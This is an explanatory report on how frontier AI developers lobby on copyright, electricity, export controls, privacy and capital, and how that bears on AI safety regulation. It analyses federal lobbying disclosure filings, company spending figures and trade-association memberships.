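# AI Developers' Political Influence on Copyright, Energy, Privacy and Export Rules, and Its Effect on Safety Regulation

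## What AI developers need from government

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They lobby governments about AI itself and also about copyright, data privacy, export limits, and the approval of power plants and power lines. Most laws in those four areas predate today's models, but they affect what developers pay and where they can sell.

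Carry-over is the effect of a company's influence in one field, such as copyright or power lines, on its success in another, such as AI safety rules. It could help or harm the company. Lobbyists who know a committee's staff from a copyright fight can call the same staff about a testing requirement. But legislators who have given the industry faster grid connections may want something in return, such as a safety rule. Carry-over may also be small, because the agencies and opponents differ from field to field. At the least, the fields compete for legislators' time. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that, as the Senate entered its last week before the November 2026 midterm elections, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned consumers' electricity costs. It described the measure as "relatively toothless".

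### Six inputs and the laws that control them

A frontier developer needs training data, electricity, chips, users' data, foreign markets and capital. The table lists the most important US law for each, and the officials who apply it.

| Input | Main US law | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Copyright Act of 1976 | Federal courts |
| Electricity | Federal Power Act, state utility law, environmental law | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, state utility commissions, local governments |
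| Chips | Export controls, tariffs | Commerce Department, the president |
| Users' data | Federal Trade Commission Act, state privacy laws | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general |
| Foreign markets | Export controls, plus the law of each foreign country | Commerce Department, foreign regulators |
| Capital | Securities Act of 1933, antitrust law | Securities and Exchange Commission, antitrust agencies |

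Developers train models on huge collections of text, images and code, much of it under copyright. Their main defense is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Because they decide case by case, a developer often learns whether its copying was lawful only after training the model. Developers can wait for the courts or ask Congress to settle the question.

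Electricity involves many more officials. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt data center campus from a SoftBank company, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Before construction starts, a project this large must go through permitting, the government reviews and approvals for power plants, power lines and the data center itself. Grid operators class it as a large load, a customer so big that its connection needs its own study and rules. Federal regulators oversee wholesale power sales and transmission between states, while states set retail rates and mostly decide where plants and lines may go. Few of these bodies have any say over AI models, so a developer's goodwill with a state utility commission may not help it much in a dispute over model testing.

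Export controls, the government's limits on selling or transferring goods, software or technology abroad, affect both chips and foreign markets. Suppliers and customers can disagree about them, since a chipmaker wants to sell to China while a US developer may prefer that its Chinese rivals not get the chips. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reported that Nvidia won approval from the Trump administration in late 2025 to sell AI chips to China, and that lawmakers dropped provisions that would have limited such sales from that year's defense bill. The controls can also apply to models. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against an export control that the government had imposed on it.

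Users' data helps developers improve their products, and some of it becomes training material. The United States has regulated this data piecemeal. The Federal Trade Commission pursues unfair or deceptive practices, a federal statute covers children under 13, and states such as California have general privacy laws. The European Union applies one regulation to nearly all personal data, so a company that sells in both places must comply with both sets of rules.

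AI developers need capital to pay for everything else, and the sums have grown quickly. OpenAI gave investors a computing target of about $600 billion in February 2026, and by July its presentation showed $856 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). A company that wants to raise money from the public must register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces disclosure rules but does not approve or disapprove the shares. Anthropic did so on October 26, 2026, with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its base offering in November came to about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

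Government is also a customer, and a dispute with it can be expensive. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district judge found in August that the government had retaliated against the company, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could drive away customers whatever the result.

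### How the companies' needs differ

Google and Meta get users, advertising revenue and a continuous supply of personal data from Search, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, so a strict privacy law would affect their main business as well as their AI models. Microsoft and Amazon also build AI models, but they rent cloud data centers to other companies and earn money even when a rival's model runs in those data centers. They therefore have a direct interest in permitting and grid rules, regardless of whose models succeed.

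OpenAI and Anthropic buy or lease most of their computing power. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. Microsoft is third among buyers at $70.9 billion, and Meta is fourth at $65.2 billion. These totals come from the newsletter's own ledger, which counts contracts at face value and includes optional amounts. OpenAI's total is hard to check because the company has made no public filing. Anthropic's prospectus is a more reliable source. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, much of it owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same document as showing roughly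 $800 billion.

Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. All four also develop their own models. These competitors therefore share an interest in cheap power and quick construction, which makes energy a natural issue for them to lobby on together. Privacy divides AI developers more, because a rule may cost Meta much more than it costs Anthropic.

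### Safety regulation and preemption

Safety regulation means binding rules that aim to reduce severe harm from advanced AI models, such as required testing, incident reporting, outside audits or limits on release. One example is California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments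 before or when they release a new model.

Every developer above the computing threshold must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people face imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law requires neither state approval before a release nor an outside audit, though a large developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, lawmakers reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every sixteen minutes.

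Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, or it can displace the state rules altogether. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal law on commercial email, took the second approach. Ford (2005), in *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act*, counted thirty-six states with antispam laws, two of which banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to it. California's ban and the federal act both took effect on January 1, 2004, and the federal act overrode the ban, letting senders email people until they opted out. The preemption clause, as published by GovInfo, displaces any state law that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", with an exception for rules against falsehood and deception. Ford argued that this exception left more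 state law in force than antispam activists feared. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* attributes the act's strong industry support to preemption.

A single AI bill could make the same kind of trade. A Senate draft of September 2026 would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whether a bill of this kind strengthens safety regulation depends on how the federal duties compare with the state duties they replace, which a count of new federal rules would not show.

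### How a bill becomes law

After a member of Congress introduces a bill, the leadership refers it to a committee with authority over the subject. The committee can hold a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on it. Most bills never get a markup, because the chair controls the schedule. In the summer of 2026, Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz was reportedly considering a July 29 markup of AI bills, but IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found nothing officially scheduled.

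A bill needs a simple majority to pass the House. In the Senate it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and reach a final vote, and neither party has held that many seats since 2010. Both chambers must pass the same text. A children's online safety bill passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 but died in the House. The president can sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects these requirements to hold back the Congress that convenes in January 2027, because some of its members want heavy AI regulation and the administration wants a light touch.

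Sponsors look for ways around these obstacles, such as the budget process, which lets some tax and spending measures pass the Senate by simple majority, and the annual defense bill, which Tech Policy Press describes as "widely viewed as must-pass" and a frequent vehicle for unrelated measures. Supporters of preempting state AI laws tried both in 2025. Senators voted 99 to 1 to strip their provision from the budget bill, according to Axios's *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). In December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

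Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September 2026 the window to act on AI before the midterms was "essentially shut". The old Congress's last chance was therefore the few weeks after the November election, when members who have lost or are retiring can still vote. Bills that do not pass by January 3, 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced.

Opponents of a federal safety rule begin with an advantage, because a committee chair or 41 senators can stop a bill, while its supporters have to win at every stage. But preemption also needs a new statute, so the companies that want it have to find sixty votes in the Senate. Senators who want safety rules can ask for them in exchange for their support.

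### Channels of influence

Companies can use public pledges to answer objections before legislators act. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI announced new data center commitments and AI policy recommendations (Deutscher, 2026). Pledges can also become legal requirements. In Senate Bill 53, California's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but judged the reporting too uneven and made it mandatory.

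Companies can argue in court as parties to a case or through amicus ("friend of the court") briefs, which outsiders file in disputes that affect them. Judges cannot trade a favorable fair use ruling for a company's consent to a testing law, so companies have little room to bargain across policy fields in court. But a ruling changes what a company still needs from Congress.

Federal agencies must generally publish a proposed rule, accept written comments and respond to the significant ones before making the rule final. They also ask for comments on broader plans. Comments are usually public and signed, so they are some of the best evidence of what a company wants. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House a single set of proposals for its AI Action Plan that covered state AI laws, export controls, copyright and energy infrastructure.

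Corporations may not give their own money to candidates for federal office. They can run a political action committee funded by employees' voluntary donations, which may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. They can also give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A super PAC's advertisements need not mention the issue its donors care about, so people cannot tell from the spending alone which policy the donors hoped to influence.

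A trade association is an organization funded by companies to lobby on their shared interests. It can take positions that no member has to defend in its own name. S&P Global (2025) reports that one such group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion. Much of the saving comes from tax revenue that the association expects from an AI productivity boom, so the estimate depends on that assumption. Companies also act through coalitions, in which organizations work together on a policy through a standing body, a joint letter or parallel lobbying.

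Direct lobbying is the most regularly documented form of influence. Companies use their own staff and outside firms, which often employ people who have worked in Congress. Bloomberg Government found that OpenAI had hired DLA Piper, whose AI practice is led by the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, and that Google, Amazon and Meta had hired a former antitrust counsel to the House Judiciary Committee, which handles both copyright and competition law. Copyright owners have paid for the same kind of access. The committee's former chairman, Bob Goodlatte, represents the Association of American Publishers and Disney on AI.

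Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026). The main record of lobbying is form LD-2, a quarterly report in which an organization states its spending, the issues it lobbied on and the bodies it contacted. Filers do not have to divide their spending by issue, so a report that lists both copyright and AI safety does not show how much the company spent on either.

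## What lobbying reports show

### One report, line by line

Anthropic filed its form LD-2 for the second quarter of 2026 on July 20, the last day allowed. The filing, *Lobbying Report* (2026), describes the company's lobbying issues in more detail than OpenAI's or Nvidia's recent reports do.

A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client and enters its income from that client on line 12 of the form. An organization with its own lobbyists files a report about itself and enters its expenses on line 13, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Anthropic's expenses were $1.97 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Under House and Senate guidance for filers, this amount should include staff pay, overhead and any fees to outside lobbying firms, which report the same fees as income.

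The filer chooses an accounting method on line 14. In its first-quarter filing, Anthropic (2026) used Method A, which follows the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 and covers only federal lobbying. NVIDIA (2026) used Method C, which follows the tax code. Method C also includes lobbying on state legislation and appeals to the public, but it covers contacts with fewer federal officials. Anthropic's $1.56 million and Nvidia's $1.29 million for that quarter therefore cover somewhat different activities.

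The filer then picks codes for general issue areas on line 15 and completes a page for each one. Anthropic used seven codes in the second quarter: computer industry, science, defense, health, consumer safety, energy and labor. On line 16 it listed specific issues, including 25 on the computer industry page. Nine were as broad as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight". Most of the others were bills, including the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act on export controls, the KIDS Act on children's online safety, the annual defense bill, and three bills on jobs and the economy.

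Anthropic put the same 25 entries on its science page, so adding up entries across pages counts the same lobbying twice. Anthropic also went from three codes in the first quarter to seven in the second, but much of that increase came from a change in how it filled in the form. It had already listed health care, energy, jobs and children's safety under the original three codes.

Line 17 lists the bodies contacted. Anthropic named the House, the Senate, the White House Office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury on its main pages, but only the House and Senate on its energy page. The Financial Times (2026), in an article that Al Bayan carried in Arabic, reported that Anthropic had never listed the Treasury before. It linked the change to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's threats to sanction Chinese AI companies that trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called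 distillation. Anthropic did list distillation as an issue, but the form does not match specific issues to agencies, so the link is plausible but unconfirmed.

Line 18 lists the lobbyists, and Anthropic named seven. Filers must disclose any congressional or senior executive branch jobs that a new lobbyist held in the previous 20 years, and Anthropic's first-quarter filing shows that some of these jobs were recent. Benjamin Merkel was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, after years as an aide to Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat. Justin Maturo left Representative Derek Tran's office in January 2026 and appeared on Anthropic's report for the same quarter. Jared Powell had been chief of staff to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, according to the filings database Legilist.

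### What the law leaves out

Each filing gives only one amount, so outsiders who want spending by issue have to choose how to divide it. The website Congress.wiki splits each filing's total evenly among the issues it lists. For Anthropic, this method would cut the share assigned to the computer industry issue from a third to a seventh between the first and second quarters of 2026, even if the lobbyists had divided their time the same way in both.

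Filers also do not have to state their position. Anthropic and Nvidia both listed the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act in 2026. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and Anthropic has publicly supported tighter controls, but a reader could not tell from the reports alone that the companies disagreed. Anthropic's entry for AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" could likewise describe lobbying for a safety testing requirement, against it, or for a weaker version.

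The reports also omit the names of the officials and the dates of the meetings. A filer who writes "U.S. Senate" may have phoned one junior aide or met with the majority leader every week.

Some people who influence policy never appear on line 18. The law treats a person as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their time for the client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who meets the president a few times a year usually does not meet that test, nor does a former senator who advises a company on strategy but never contacts the government on its behalf. Method A mostly excludes advertising, public relations and research grants. Public comments to agencies and testimony to committees do not count as lobbying contacts, so OpenAI's March 2025 proposals to the White House did not have to appear on an LD-2.

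Each state sets its own disclosure rules for state lobbying, so a federal report will generally not show what a company spent in Sacramento on Senate Bill 53. This matters because states have passed the main AI safety laws in the United States. ProPublica, which runs a public database of federal filings, warns that some organizations include state lobbying or legal work in them anyway. Since 2025, a lobbying firm need not register federally for a client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter, and an organization with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less. Campaign money is reported to a different agency.

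### Spending by company

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI barely lobbied in Washington. The table shows how fast that changed.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023, whole year | $210,000 | $260,000 |
| 2024, first half | $250,000 | $800,000 |
| 2024, second half | $470,000 | $960,000 |
| 2025, first quarter | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | $920,000 | $620,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | $1,010,000 | $920,000 |
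| 2025, fourth quarter | $840,000 | $890,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | $1,560,000 | $1,020,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | $1,970,000 | $1,200,000 |

Anthropic's amounts from 2024 onward come from its own reports, with the corrected figure for the second quarter of 2025. The 2023 amount comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) and includes only fees to outside firms, because the company had not yet registered its own lobbyists. OpenAI's figures for 2023 and early 2024 come from the research group OpenSecrets, as summarized in *AI Lobby Expands*. The $890,000 is from OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025.

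The established companies still spend much more, as the next table shows in millions of dollars.

| Company | Third quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.36 |
| Google | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | 1.01 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 1.24 (average for 2025) | 1.29 | 1.25 |
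| OpenAI | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives the 2025 figures for the four largest spenders, and most of their 2026 figures are from The Next Web and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Microsoft's amount for the first quarter of 2026 is calculated from the 13 percent rise The Next Web reported for the second quarter. Nvidia's average is calculated from the $4.97 million it reported for all of 2025.

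The seven companies together spent about $21 million in each of the first two quarters of 2026. The headlines about record lobbying refer to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose combined share rose from about 12 percent to 15 percent. Meta was again the largest spender among the big technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). None of these sums is large for the companies. Anthropic's record lobbying spending in the second quarter equaled about half an hour of revenue at its early 2026 rate.

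Higher spending can be a sign of influence or of trouble. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lack of enforceable rules was a direct result of the lobbying. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that companies were spending so much because Americans were demanding regulation. Both could be right, but Anthropic's record fits Steinhauser's account better. Its lobbying followed the government's actions, and its largest quarters came when it was doing badly in Washington. Spending jumped in the quarter when it was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and rose again in the quarter when the Commerce Department imposed an export control on it.

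### Why totals for the same quarter differ

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, examined the lobbying reports for the third quarter of 2026. Its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But the amounts the three companies reported for that quarter ($1.97 million, $1.2 million and $1.25 million) add up to only $4.42 million, which leaves about $1.7 million unaccounted for.

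The third-quarter figures show a similar gap. The Albanian news site 24 Orë (2026), also using the official filings, reported that the same three companies spent nearly $6 million, roughly $1.5 million less than POGO's figure.

The most likely explanation is that POGO added the outside firms' income to the companies' own expenses. If a company followed the guidance, its line 13 already includes those fees, so adding them counts them twice.

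Other published totals contain this mistake, and one can be reconstructed exactly. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, gave Anthropic's cumulative spending through the third quarter of 2025 as $4.94 million. Anthropic's own reports for that period add up to $3.92 million if one counts both the original report for the second quarter of 2025 ($910,000) and the amended one that replaced it ($920,000). Legis1 also listed three outside firms that had received $620,000, $220,000 and $180,000, and adding that $1.02 million gives $4.94 million. Without the superseded report, and with outside fees counted only for 2023, before Anthropic reported its own expenses, the total is about $3.2 million, so Legis1's figure is about 50 percent too high.

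The Washington Examiner's figures fit the same pattern. It put Anthropic's spending in the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million, while the company reported $840,000. The $260,000 difference could plausibly be a quarter's fees to outside firms.

Nvidia's totals vary even more. CBS News put the company's 2025 lobbying at $10.5 million. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) found that Nvidia's own team had reported $4.97 million and that the filings did not explain $3.7 million of the CBS total. The remaining $1.8 million or so presumably came from outside firms' reports, which is a little over $450,000 a quarter. Adding Anthropic's $260,000 gives about $700,000 a quarter in late 2025. OpenAI's outside firms would add to this, and all three companies may have paid more in 2026. Outside fees could plausibly make up the $1.7 million, though these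 figures do not prove they make up all of it.

The error seems to have led POGO to overstate how much the companies spent and understate how quickly their spending was growing. On the companies' own reports, spending rose by about a third between the second and third quarters, from $4.42 million to nearly $6 million. POGO's figure is only 23 percent because the extra $1.5 million to $1.7 million it counted hardly changed between the quarters. POGO's estimate of about $37 million since the start of 2024 probably contains the same error.

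Adding the reports would be correct only if a company wrongly left outside fees out of line 13, because the outside firms' reports would then be the only record of those fees. Line 13 is a single number, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes them. The Revolving Door Project, another watchdog group, lists OpenAI's $1.02 million for the first quarter of 2026 and then, as a separate item, its payment to the lobbying firm Miller Strategies. A reader could easily assume that the payment came on top of the $1.02 million.

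### What the $130 million counts

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington's lobbying firms earned a record of almost $130 million from work related to AI in 2025. They earned $37.2 million of it in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. The total leaves out what companies pay their own lobbyists, and therefore most of what Meta or Anthropic reports on line 13. Adding it to the figures in the tables above would count some fees twice.

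The total may also include money that had little to do with AI. A lobbying firm's quarterly report gives one income figure per client, even if the firm lobbied for that client on taxes, trade and AI. An analyst must either count the whole fee or estimate how much of it was for AI lobbying.

Many of the clients have no interest in safety regulation. Coretsu, a startup that offers AI tools to the government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to an article republished by Mehlman Consulting. Only Microsoft paid outside firms more for AI lobbying. Some companies hire lobbyists to introduce them to procurement officials, and others want early warning of new rules. Joseph Hoefer, who leads AI work at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said much of the work was helping companies "make sure they're not blindsided".

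Other groups count organizations or lobbyists instead of dollars. OpenSecrets searched the forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and found more than 550 organizations in the first half of 2024, compared with 460 in all of 2023. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, also counted reports that mentioned data centers or autonomous vehicles. This wider search includes power companies that lobbied on data centers without mentioning AI, but it also includes carmakers.

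By contrast, *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), from the political reform group Issue One, counts all lobbying by 11 technology companies, whatever the subject, and finds that they spent $20 million in the first quarter of 2026. That total is easy to check against the filings, but it is a poor measure of lobbying on AI, because Meta would spend heavily in Washington even if it had no AI models.

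### Issues other than AI

The companies' lists of issues differ in ways that mostly follow from their businesses. The table leaves out entries about AI models themselves.

| Company | Other issues listed | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Export controls, energy, health care, jobs, children's online safety, defense procurement | Second quarter 2026 |
| OpenAI | Copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy | Second quarter 2026 |
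| Nvidia | Chip export controls, energy, competition policy, workforce | First quarter 2026 |
| Meta | Privacy, encryption, cross-border data, children's online safety, copyright, chips, energy | First half of 2026 |
| Google | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, workforce training | First quarter 2026 |
| Microsoft | Taxes, digital trade, software patents, copyright, cloud computing, children's online safety | First quarter 2026 |
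| Amazon | Taxes, trade, privacy, online safety, content moderation | Third quarter 2025 |

The entries for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and most of those for Meta, come from Axios's summaries of the filings, including *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Amazon's entries are less specific because they come from Axios's description of the five largest technology companies as a group.

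The lobbying reports of the two leading AI startups, OpenAI and Anthropic, differ on whether they list copyright. OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025 has a separate page on it. In the third quarter, OpenAI spent $920,000 on lobbying and concentrated on copyright, according to Legis1's summary of that filing. Anthropic did not list copyright in either of its first two reports of 2026. The Next Web merged the two companies' lists when it described them as lobbying on "cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing, and defence procurement", so its description doesn't show this difference. Anthropic may still have discussed copyright under one of its broader entries, but it named 15 bills and budget measures on one page, so it would probably have named a copyright bill if it had worked on one.

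Privacy is a major subject for Meta, whose entries on encryption and cross-border data reflect its social networks and messaging services. OpenAI lists privacy in a single word. Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta list energy in their reports, and OpenAI's entry for "cloud computing and infrastructure" could include it.

Antitrust lobbying is hard to trace because the form groups it with labor and workplace issues under one code, LBR. A search for LBR would turn up Anthropic's second-quarter report, which lists only jobs and the economy under that code, and Nvidia's first-quarter report, which includes "competition policy". Gold's article on the third quarter reported that AI labs were now lobbying on antitrust, which makes the subject a recent addition. One lab might want legal protection for cooperating with rivals on safety, which some antitrust lawyers consider risky under current law, while another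 might want regulators to examine a competitor's deal with a chipmaker or cloud provider. The entry "antitrust" could describe either request, though only the first bears directly on safety regulation.

Hoefer told the Financial Times that no single playbook covers a technology that involves chips, energy, defense and social media at once. Yet the reports show that companies assign several fields to the same people, which some kinds of carry-over require. The three lobbyists Anthropic named on its energy page, Cimino, Maturo and Powell, also worked on AI legislation and oversight. Powell's former employer, McMorris Rodgers, chaired the House committee that handles both energy and data privacy. At OpenAI, Meghan Dorn and Matt Rimkunas lobbied on copyright as well as on AI in general, and Nvidia listed the same five people on every page of its first-quarter report. This overlap proves that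 the companies did not keep separate teams for separate fields, but not that anyone offered support on one issue in return for help on another. A lobbyist who did so in a single conversation would report it as two unrelated entries.

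## Trade associations and alliances

A lobbying report names a company's own lobbyists but not the trade associations that also lobby for it. Amazon calls the associations' work "indirect lobbying" in its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025). The company spent about $17.73 million on its own federal lobbying that year. The statement also lists every association, nonprofit and similar group to which Amazon's public policy office paid $10,000 or more. The hundreds of groups listed include the Data Center Coalition, the Cato Institute and the Adult Beverage Alliance.

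### Why companies let an association speak for them

An association gives a young company access that would otherwise take years to build. TechNet, a network of technology executives, holds an annual lobby day in Washington, and Axios reported that congressional leaders usually listen to its members. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) also reports that growing companies want such groups to help them oppose bills they dislike.

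Companies also use associations to keep their brands away from unpopular positions. In *The Lobbyist in the Garage* (2018), Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group critical of Google, examined Engine, which advocates for startups. Engine took Google's side on patents, anti-piracy bills and net neutrality, but it stayed silent on antitrust and on startups' access to the big platforms. Google's influence could explain that silence, but so could disagreement among startups about antitrust. Amazon, Google and Meta listed Engine among the groups they supported or worked with in 2025.

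The Data Center Coalition, which represents companies that own or rent large data centers, set up a separate nonprofit called Virginia Connects. *Amidst Boom, Data Center Lobby Expands Its Influence, Spending, and Tactics* (Hendrix, 2025) describes the nonprofit's videos, which praised data centers over images of fighter jets, the Kremlin and Xi Jinping. One had 5.7 million views on an account with fewer than 200 subscribers. Virginians who saw it would have had no obvious reason to connect it to Amazon or Google, which are members of the coalition.

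An association can also defend a company that its competitors might not want to defend by name. In March 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet, the software group BSA and the Software & Information Industry Association wrote to the White House about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. They warned that singling out any one American company in this way would have unintended consequences (CCIA, 2026). Companies with federal contracts could therefore back Anthropic without signing anything themselves, although CCIA's announcement does not identify the members who wanted the letter.

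### How an association settles on a position

Staff at a typical association draft a letter or testimony, circulate it to members, and soften or drop whatever an important member cannot accept. Associations differ in what makes a member important.

The Data Center Coalition ties influence to membership tier. According to its *Membership Opportunities*, the top tier offers the "Highest Level of Strategic Influence" to organizations that want to lead on priorities and policy direction. The next tier guarantees a role in governance, while general members get advocacy updates and communications. The upper tiers are open only to companies with at least 150 megawatts of data center capacity in several US markets. A company that leases at least 50 megawatts can join as a "large end user", which would suit OpenAI or Anthropic, but the coalition describes no governance role for that tier.

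The Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology group, by contrast gives its corporate partners neither a vote nor a veto and keeps to its principles when partners disagree, according to its own description in National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*. This gives its staff more freedom, but partners can still stop paying. Microsoft reviews its memberships every year and refuses to support groups that spend heavily on working against its direct business interests, so an association's staff would know that limit even if members had no formal veto.

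Associations whose members disagree often choose wording that each member can accept. OpenAI and Microsoft both belong to BSA (the Business Software Alliance), which wants a targeted federal override of state AI laws, according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'*. The phrase "preemption with precision" suits a member that wants most state laws gone as well as one that would keep some. MLex's *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says* reports that BSA similarly welcomed the House draft on preemption while offering points for further discussion.

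Sometimes an association takes a firm position but adds a disclaimer. The Data Center Coalition, for example, states in a footnote to its testimony that its views do not necessarily reflect those of each member.

### Which developers belong to which groups

The table combines press reports, the associations' announcements, and the lists that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft publish. Most of the companies' lists are for 2025, but Microsoft's is for its 2024 fiscal year.

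| Group | Main fields | Frontier developers on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TechNet | Energy permitting, taxes, AI rules, copyright, antitrust | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Competition, consumer protection, AI rules | Amazon, Google, Meta |
| Chamber of Progress | Copyright, privacy | Amazon, Google, and Meta as of 2024 |
| Data Center Coalition | Electricity, permitting, state taxes | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
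| Business Software Alliance (BSA) | AI rules, preemption, business software | Microsoft, OpenAI |
| AI Infrastructure Coalition (launched November 2025) | Energy, manufacturing, finance | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety practices for frontier models | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that admits companies with proven frontier models and a commitment to safety, is the only group that includes all six developers. TechNet is the only group that regularly lobbies Congress and has both OpenAI and Anthropic as members. According to TechNet's *Member Announcements*, OpenAI joined just before Anthropic, and both joined before October 2024. Google and Amazon have more influence there because their top policy executives sit on TechNet's executive council. None of these records lists xAI as a member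 of any group in the table.

A group's absence from a company's list is weak evidence that the company is not a member. Microsoft's list omits BSA, although MLex reports that Microsoft belongs to it. The list covers only payments by one Microsoft department, so another department may pay BSA. Meta's list, which it calls "representative", omits the Chamber of Progress. A June 2024 Hollywood Reporter article, which Currier quotes on a copyright blog, names Meta as a member, so Meta may have left the group or just not listed it. The lists also change. The Tech Transparency Project found that Google removed 214 groups from its list in February 2025 and added 101. Amazon and Meta both list AI Progress, and Google lists a Center for AI Progress, which may be the same organization.

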